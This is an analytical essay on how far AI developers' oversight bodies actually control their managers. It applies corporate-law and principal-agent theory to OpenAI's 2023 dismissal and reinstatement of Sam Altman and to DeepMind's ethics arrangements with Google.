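# Formal and de facto control in the governance of AI developers

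## Formal authority and real control

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have given a body outside management the right to refuse managers' decisions. This body is a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Facebook, now Meta, let its users vote on some of its policies between 2009 and 2012. These bodies have formal authority, which is the right under law, charter or contract to make or veto a decision. De facto control, or real control, is the ability to determine what the company decides when the parties disagree, regardless of who has formal authority. An oversight body, meaning a board, trust, committee or electorate with formal authority over a company's managers, may lack real control, in which case it is a weak safeguard.

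The dismissal of a chief executive shows how formal authority can differ from real control. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* (OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies), the board of directors manages the business or directs its management, and officers such as the chief executive serve on terms that the bylaws or the board set. Unless the company's own documents require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of seven, four can meet and three can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but other people had ways to make the decision fail, and he was chief executive again within days. Identifying who might have such power in a given company requires knowing the parts that make up companies.

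### Who stands above the managers, and who can sue

Shareholders elect a company's directors. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, under the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019). Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason, but they generally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders must also approve a sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets, under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Otherwise they leave the business to the board. The chief executive answers to the directors, who answer to the shareholders, so a chief executive who holds or can rally a majority of the votes can remove directors who want to dismiss him.

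Shareholders' voting power need not match their economic stake. Each class of shares has its own voting and economic rights, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* permits classes with full, limited or no voting powers. According to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a page in an online law casebook, Facebook, Google and Twitter gave founders shares with ten votes each, while the public got one vote a share or none. If the other shares carry one vote each, a founder with 10 of every 100 shares casts 100 votes against the others' 90. A charter can also let one class alone elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. This device matters most for oversight bodies, because a few shares with hardly any claim on the profits can carry the right to fill board seats. The letter in a class's name has no fixed meaning, so "Class N" refers to the nonprofit's controlling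 shares at OpenAI and to non-voting shares at Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code, a charter amendment can change the rights of a class or create new classes.

A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit organisation that holds controlling rights in a business. It has no shareholders, and its directors may well choose their own successors. Delaware law gives such organisations wide freedom to arrange their management in their charters. Since no investor has a financial stake in whether the nonprofit pursues its mission, the state's attorney general is usually responsible for holding it to that mission.

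A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and decide in a way that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. The public benefit does not give them any duty to members of the public. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

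Only shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In an ordinary company, according to H2O, a shareholder with a holding of any size may bring a derivative suit, in which the shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. The main condition, under the Delaware Code's *Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*, is that the shareholder held stock at the time of the transaction in dispute. If a PBC's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock where that is less than 2%. For a company worth $100 billion, they would need about $2 billion of stock before a listing and $2 million afterwards. An oversight body whose power rests on a handful of special voting shares could fall short of the threshold on its own.

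A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, so someone else must. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also covers older trusts, calls this person an "enforcer", appointed by the trust document or, failing that, by the state's Court of Chancery. A person whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the founders can prevent even this by using the trust document to give one person the exclusive right to sue. If a trust has enforcers, the trustees and others can modify it by agreement out of court only if each enforcer consents or at least does not object. Members of the public therefore cannot sue to enforce the purpose of a Delaware PBC or a Delaware purpose trust, although they are often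 the people it concerns.

Shareholder suits also need evidence. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records to an exclusive list of items, according to *Delaware Revamps Its General Corporation Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

### Why the person with the right to decide often does not

The fear that managers escape the control of the people they answer to is much older than AI. Its classic statement is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shares in large American companies had become spread among so many small owners that none had the stake or the means to direct the managers. As a result, they argued, managers had come to control property they did not own.

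Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole later formalised the worry in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which uses "real authority" to mean de facto control. The paper starts from the common observation that shareholders have limited control over boards, which top executives may in turn dominate, and builds a model in which control follows information. The model has a principal and an agent, who could be a board and its management. They can carry out at most one project, and all the projects look alike until someone investigates. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets αB on average, and if hers does, he gets βb on average. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests coincide.

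Information costs effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost g_P(E), and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). Some projects are bad enough for each side that neither would choose blind. When the principal has the formal authority, three things can happen. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If she is not and he is, she accepts his proposal, since it is worth something to her and a guess of her own could be much worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The payoffs follow:

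u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

Suppose E = 0.1 and e = 0.8, as might be the case for a part-time board and a full-time executive. The principal then decides 10% of matters, and the agent decides 72% (0.9 × 0.8) without having the right to decide any of them. Nothing happens in the remaining 18%.

If α is 0.5, the principal gets 0.1B + 0.72 × 0.5B = 0.46B by keeping the formal right, before the cost of effort. If she gave the right to the agent, he would choose whenever he was informed, and she would choose only in the 2% of matters where she alone knew the answer. She would then get 0.4B + 0.02B = 0.42B. At these levels of effort, the right to decide adds 0.04B, because it changes the outcome only when both are informed and want different things, which happens in 4% of matters.

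Delaware law does little to discourage directors from deferring to the chief executive. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a director who approves the chief executive's recommendation based on the chief executive's own reports runs little legal risk.

In the model, the principal investigates less the more she trusts the agent and the harder he works. The agent works less the more often she overrules him, so a vigilant board receives fewer proposals. Overload and urgency both make the principal more likely to approve proposals without checking them. Spreading the benefit of oversight over several principals can have the same effect, because each leaves the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole also show that an agent with early information that would make the principal's inquiries easier gains by sharing it only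 if β is greater than e. In the example above, a manager would want a better-informed board only if the board's favourite project gave him more than 80% of what his own would. Managers who disagree sharply with their board therefore have good reason to withhold such information.

The principal's rubber-stamping depends on the basic model's assumption that the agent's preferred project never harms her, which is doubtful for AI. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption in a footnote. If some projects would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, and the agent can supply evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules those projects out. A body worried about dangerous systems could in principle do the same by requiring managers to show that a system is not dangerous before launching it, but it would need the competence to check their evidence.

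They also consider a principal who can step in only after a project has begun, at some cost c. She lets a bad choice stand when her loss is smaller than c and overrules it when her loss is larger. Dismissing a chief executive looks a lot like this, with c made up of departing staff, frightened investors and lost time. In the model, however, an informed principal always gets her way, because nobody replaces her, sues her or threatens to resign. The model therefore explains well why boards approve things they would reject if they knew more, but it does little to explain why some boards knew what they wanted and could not enforce it.

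### How to tell who is in control

Control is hard to observe because people may be ordered to do what they would have done anyway. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl compared a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right with a policeman who tells drivers to turn off a road when they would have gone straight ahead. The drivers do what both men say, but only the policeman has power, because only he changes what they do. Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 when the president appeals for it on television and 0.1 when he does not, the president's power in this matter is 0.3. An oversight body's power over a launch would be the probability that the company drops the launch when the body objects, minus the probability that it would drop the launch without an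 objection.

Control is therefore visible only where the two sides want different things. A committee that approves forty launches out of forty may have no control, or it may agree with the managers. Dahl also warns that the person who announces a policy may not have originated it. In his example, the president of the imaginary XYZ Corporation announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but an investigator finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand. Managers may likewise have proposed a safety policy that a board announces.

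A third possible explanation for the forty approvals is that the managers never propose anything the committee would reject. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, who could recall only one occasion when public opinion had forced the office to change its policy, and concluded that the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react and chose policies accordingly, so they seldom had to reverse them. A veto may likewise shape proposals without being used. For this reason, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but correcting the count for proposals that agents never made because they expected a refusal.

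A company can claim that any body that has never refused anything holds a silent veto, so the claim needs separate evidence. Minutes, drafts or testimony could show that managers changed or abandoned a plan because they expected the body to object. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at whom people inside the organisation court. Managers who spend weeks persuading a committee before a vote presumably think the vote matters. The best evidence of control is that the body refused something the managers badly wanted and the refusal held. Friedrich thought one such reversal made it likely that the same group had also influenced many decisions it did not reverse.

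If an oversight body refuses a proposal and the managers get their way regardless, they have less reason to anticipate its reactions in future, so a single public defeat probably weakens its influence over later decisions too. It is also evidence against control if the body learns of important decisions only after they are made, or if the managers can change its membership or powers once it disagrees with them. A long run of approvals is weak evidence either way, and so is a refusal on a matter the managers cared little about. A company's statement that its board has the final word is evidence of formal authority only. Newspapers report open fights but not quiet deterrence, so outsiders will tend to hear more about the failures of oversight bodies than about their successes.

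### Six questions

Six questions can be used to judge a nonprofit, a trust and a vote by the same standard. The first three cover how an oversight body ordinarily works, and the last three cover what happens when someone resists it.

1. Who selects the body? Members whom the managers chose may agree with them for that reason alone, and elections are no sure remedy, since leaders can come to dominate those too, as the sociologist Robert Michels argued of political parties.
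2. What does it know? It matters whether the body has sources of its own or depends on the managers' reports, and whether it learns of a decision before or after it takes effect.
3. What can it do alone? Some bodies can stop a launch or dismiss a chief executive by their own vote, while others can only advise, or need the consent of investors or another board.
4. What does using its power cost? A right that the body can exercise only by wrecking the company, or the mission it is there to protect, will deter managers only if they believe that the body would go that far.
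5. Who can take the power away? Shareholders might amend the charter, an owner might dissolve the body, or managers might replace its members, and the speed with which they can do so counts as well.
6. Who outside will enforce it? Somebody, whether an attorney general, an enforcer or a shareholder with a large enough stake, must have both the right to go to court and a reason to do it.

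## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the fifth day they had agreed to take him back, and most of them were leaving the board. The case is unusually informative because the two sides openly wanted different things, and because most of the main participants later testified under oath in a lawsuit.

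### The board's powers on paper

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI more capable than people, would benefit all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would need huge sums, as Fortune (2023) recounted, and they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, and any profit beyond that went to the nonprofit. A later rule change was to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

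Employees and outside investors held their interests in a partnership. By signing its agreement, they accepted that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership and that the partnership would serve the nonprofit's charitable purposes, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The partnership owned a majority of another company, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Microsoft's stake was therefore two levels below the nonprofit and gave it no vote over the nonprofit's directors. No investor had a seat on the board. The directors also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation.

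Six people sat on the board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They held no equity in OpenAI. With all six directors voting, they needed at least one insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

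Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It also supplied cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial, it received an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology (OpenAI kept the right to do so too), the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected this commercial use.

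Altman presented the board as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after the board had tried to fire him.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (trial exhibits in Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day. The directors gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered them in their duties, and no example. They also removed Brockman as chair but let him keep his job, and he resigned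 in protest. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. The merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that Toner was its strongest supporter, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has publicly disputed his account of her role, as Marketing AI Institute noted.

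On Sunday the directors issued a statement defending the dismissal, but in private they were already negotiating. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. The directors had appointed Murati to replace Altman, but by then she had apparently rehired him. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

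On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The same day, OpenAI employees published a letter telling the directors to resign and to reinstate both men. The signatories said they might otherwise quit and join Altman at Microsoft, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although the letter demanded his resignation, and he publicly expressed regret that day (Fortune, 2023).

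Reports of the number of signatures differ because it rose through the day. Early counts gave 505 of 700 employees, though 700 was evidently too low a figure for the whole staff. By the afternoon more than 700 of about 770 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day the count had reached 747 of 770 (97%), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

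Many of these employees also had money at stake that week. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. Once Altman returned, the sale was set to continue, and Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

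Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and Sutskever voted for it. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. On 29 November OpenAI confirmed these changes and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board. Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees or customers. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

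### Why a lawful decision failed

Nobody has shown that the dismissal was unlawful. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Investors could not outvote the directors, and employees had no vote. The directors could have refused to resign, but they could not have run OpenAI without its employees.

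A threat to resign is usually weak, because each employee bears the risk alone. Microsoft removed most of that risk. Nadella had offered to hire everyone, and within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft's lawyers had finished setting up a subsidiary that could do so, according to The American Bazaar. The signatories said only that they might leave, so signing committed them to nothing. Each new signature also made staying look worse, because an employee who stayed might be left without colleagues and with shares of doubtful value. An employee with no strong opinion of Altman therefore had good reason to sign once several hundred others had.

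The share sale probably strengthened this motive, though by an unknown amount. If employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but the true average was probably lower because other holders could also sell. Sutskever has said under oath that he was not worried about his own stake that weekend.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing, held rights in its technology and had offered to hire its staff. If the employees had moved, Microsoft would have had the people, the machines and a licence to the existing technology, and the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Microsoft therefore did not need to threaten to cut off money or computing. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology. He also said that he wanted to keep Altman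 and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. The offer protected Microsoft's investment whichever side won, and it weakened the directors whether or not Nadella meant it to.

The directors had no comparable partner. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's models could not have advanced as they did without a great deal of money for computing, and a nonprofit board was unlikely to find another source of billions of dollars over a weekend. The talks with Anthropic may have been an attempt to solve part of this problem, since a merger would have brought in managers who did not depend on Altman.

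The directors also gave little explanation to the people whose support they needed. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them. Shear, whom they had chosen, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Yet they had evidence in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the outside directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever has said under oath that he sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak.

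Many of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, so publishing it would have exposed the person the directors had just put in charge. Murati did not volunteer the information either, and Toner testified that she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. According to Toner, Murati had also told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" the decision. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati was the only person who could have legitimized the decision.

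In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that depends on its managers for information ends up approving what they propose. Toner has described something similar at OpenAI. She said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied (Fortune, 2024). The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. At the trial, Toner said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The model has a single agent, however, and OpenAI's directors became better informed because two other executives, Sutskever and Murati, disagreed with Altman and told them so.

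This route gave the directors a case against Altman that had not been well tested. Sutskever has said under oath that he did not check several of the memo's claims with the people they concerned, and that he has since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. The directors knew even less about how employees would react. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

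In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who overrules a project knows what the consequences will be. OpenAI's directors had to decide without knowing them. Over the following three days, employees and Microsoft determined the consequences, and could keep making them worse until the directors gave in. A board in this position may correctly judge that a chief executive should go and still be unable to tell whether the consequences of dismissing him will be acceptable.

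### What came out later

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers as a committee to oversee an inquiry, and they hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons, and that a breakdown of trust with Altman had led to the dismissal. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

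OpenAI published only a summary of the review, as OODAloop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the same settlement that brought Altman back, which is some reason for caution about their independence, although Sutskever has said under oath that he has no reason to doubt it. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not mean the dismissal was unjustified, since a board may dismiss a chief executive because it no longer believes him, even if it has other options.

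WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Some later evidence seems to conflict with this finding. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment that was not conducive to the development of safe AGI, and Murati told Altman by text that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Both can be true if the directors objected to no particular product but believed that they could not supervise Altman because they distrusted his reports. Toner's testimony supports this interpretation. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, she described no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

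Toner gave this evidence in Musk v. Altman, a suit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2018, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the trial, Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), but she also described her concerns as "completely management related". Altman spoke of misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

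The people involved disagreed much less about why the dismissal failed. Sutskever had spent a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he nonetheless signed the staff letter, and later voted for reinstatement, to keep the company from being destroyed. Nadella said he had feared a mass departure. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

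All of these witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI, Murati now ran another AI company, Nadella's company was a defendant, and Toner had lost her seat. Their agreement on this point deserves more weight than any single account, especially because the text messages date from the weekend itself. Even so, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the precise dynamics as still contested three years later.

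### Did the board have real control?

Soon after Altman's return, the philosopher Toby Ord said it had turned out that the board could not fire him. On this view, the nonprofit's control had never been real, and the 2019 structure gave the public an empty assurance.

The outcome supports Ord on the main point, but he overstates it. The directors removed Altman for several days and obtained some concessions in return for taking him back. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, one of the directors who had removed them stayed on the board, and an outside firm investigated. During the negotiations Altman wrote to Murati that he was still willing to walk away if that would help. He may not have meant it, but the remark suggests that the participants were not certain of the result on Sunday night. The directors had some power over the terms on which OpenAI continued, but apparently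 very little over who would lead it.

Nadella called the affair "amateur city", and many of the facts WilmerHale established support that description. Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was rushed, and he attributed this to the board's inexperience. A more careful board would have secured Murati's open support beforehand, given the staff concrete reasons on the day of the dismissal, and prepared Microsoft for the news. If these steps would have been enough for the dismissal to hold, the board had real control but used it badly.

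It is hard to judge whether advance notice and better reasons would have been enough to make the dismissal last. Advance notice carried a serious risk, because Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them, and Nadella took Altman's side as soon as the conflict began. Better reasons might not have persuaded the staff either, since Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone and both signed the letter. By Monday, though, they were reacting to the prospect of collapse, which Sutskever at least gave as his reason. If both had explained the dismissal to their colleagues on Friday, before hundreds of people had taken sides in public, the threat to leave might never have grown so large. The directors therefore probably lost their best chance by handling the dismissal as they did, but even a better-prepared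 board would have faced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and the staff's financial interest in Altman's return.

The staff's actions can also be seen more favourably. The directors answered to no electorate and were about to destroy an organisation whose work they did not know well. Nearly everyone who did know it objected, and the employees' letter accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission as well as its business. A board that can act in secret on a disputed memo arguably needs a check of its own, and only the employees were both able and willing to provide one.

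The circumstances of the letter weaken this argument considerably. Altman discussed with Murati when to send it, and she called it "our petition" in a text to a Microsoft executive, so it was partly a tool of the executives whose authority was in dispute. The signatories criticised the directors for replacing Murati, probably without knowing that she had helped to build the case for the dismissal and had set conditions on serving. Most of them had not seen the evidence. Their colleagues could see who had signed, and many signatories stood to gain from the pending share sale, whereas the outside directors held no equity. The employees were an effective check on the board, but they had neither the information nor the independence to judge on humanity's behalf whether Altman should lead the company.

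### The six questions in 2023

1. Who selected the body? Directors elected new directors, and Altman sat among them. The majority against him arose partly by chance. Sutskever has said under oath that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it infeasible until several directors left in quick succession. After the reinstatement, Nadella and Altman exchanged texts about candidates for the new board.

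2. What did it know? It had little regular information about the company and learned of at least one major launch from the press of social media. Its evidence against Altman came mainly from two executives who did not defend the dismissal in public once the staff revolted.

3. What could it do alone? It could dismiss the chief executive, appoint a successor and remove its own chairman on the signatures of four people. It had no way to make the staff accept a successor.

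4. What did using its power cost? Potentially the whole company. Sutskever has testified that when executives warned the directors of this, Toner answered that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A charity devoted to humanity might indeed prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one. But the employees were ready to continue the work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have stood above them, so the directors could have wrecked OpenAI without stopping the research they worried about.

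5. Who could take the power away? Formally, only the directors themselves. Weeks before the dismissal, Altman and Sutskever had discussed asking Toner to leave, after she published an article that was critical of OpenAI, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. In practice Altman, the staff and Microsoft together forced out three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Nadella signalled on the Monday that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance, as Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported, and Microsoft had its observer nine days later.

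6. Who outside would enforce it? Nobody who could act in time. A court might have confirmed that the dismissal was valid, and the attorney general could have defended the nonprofit's purpose, but neither could have ordered 747 people to keep working for the directors' choice of chief executive.

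## DeepMind and xAI: protections refused or withdrawn by the owner

Sam Altman's supporters could not outvote OpenAI's directors and had to force them out by other means, which an owner with most of the votes rarely needs to do. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and in 2021 it reportedly ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with a legal commitment to benefit the public, and xAI dropped that commitment the following year.

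### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders were in a strong bargaining position when they sold the company to Google. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, the company had plenty of cash, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, planned to pay for research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it.

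This 2019 account relies on unnamed sources. The person who described the contract thought it had solid legal backing. A second source said that all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The contract probably existed, since DeepMind could easily have denied it and did not, but outsiders have little basis for judging its strength.

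The agreement's strength would have depended largely on who could enforce it. If Google had broken it, DeepMind would have had the claim, but Google was DeepMind's only shareholder and could normally replace the directors who would have to decide to sue. The two companies could also have agreed to amend the contract, with Google in effect controlling both. The agreement avoided this problem only if somebody whom Google could not replace, such as the founders personally, also had the right to enforce it. The board's main power also took effect only once DeepMind built AGI, so somebody would have had to decide when that had happened. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors had the right to decide this.

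Hassabis had informal sources of power as well. Many employees felt more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather have them work for it at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, a Google founder who then ran its parent company, Alphabet, was sympathetic. But DeepMind needed Google's money. In 2017 it billed Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million.

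### DeepMind Health

The first visible test came in health care, where the evidence is better. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division under Suleyman. The division built Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Because the work used hospital patients' records, Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also wrote that "at no stage" would DeepMind link patient data with Google accounts, products or services.

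In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and news broke five days later that DeepMind Health would become part of it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to records Hodson cites from Freedom of Information requests. DeepMind denied breaking Suleyman's promise. It said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products merely because Streams had become a Google service.

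One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017. According to several people familiar with the event, he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight, and Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality to DeepMind and could speak openly. A panel that can publish its findings does make a broken promise more embarrassing, but this one could not stop a transfer. Bracken's proposal would probably not have changed that, because the owner of a subsidiary can usually replace its non-executive directors.

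### Google's external council

On 26 March 2019 Google introduced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The council was to meet four times that year (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). One member, Joanna Bryson, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the agenda for the first meeting included a whole day of looking for weaknesses in a proposed policy on face recognition.

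Google's external advisory council on AI never met. Within a week of its announcement, one invitee had declined to join and Google staff had petitioned against another. On 4 April, Google added a note to the announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending the project.

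The staff's petition was about who sat on the council. Google could have replaced the disputed member or let the others meet, but it closed the council nine days after introducing it, and it needed nobody's consent. The council could only have given advice, but it would have seen policies before Google adopted them, an advantage OpenAI's board did not always have.

### The end of the talks and the merger with Google Brain

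Meanwhile DeepMind's managers were seeking a more independent structure. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spinout, which would have made DeepMind a partly separate company, and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The nonprofit structure would have gone further, because Alphabet might have lost its power to choose the directors.

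Either change needed the consent of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner. The founders could have walked away from a deal in 2013, but after the sale they could only request changes. Formal independence might also have achieved little, because DeepMind would still have needed someone to cover losses of hundreds of millions of pounds, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

Singh adds that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear what became of the 2014 agreement. The Journal's account of the talks and Hodson's account of the contract both relied on anonymous sources. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis became head of the combined group and gained influence over Google's AI as a whole, but DeepMind was no longer a separate organisation that could keep its technology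 from Google.

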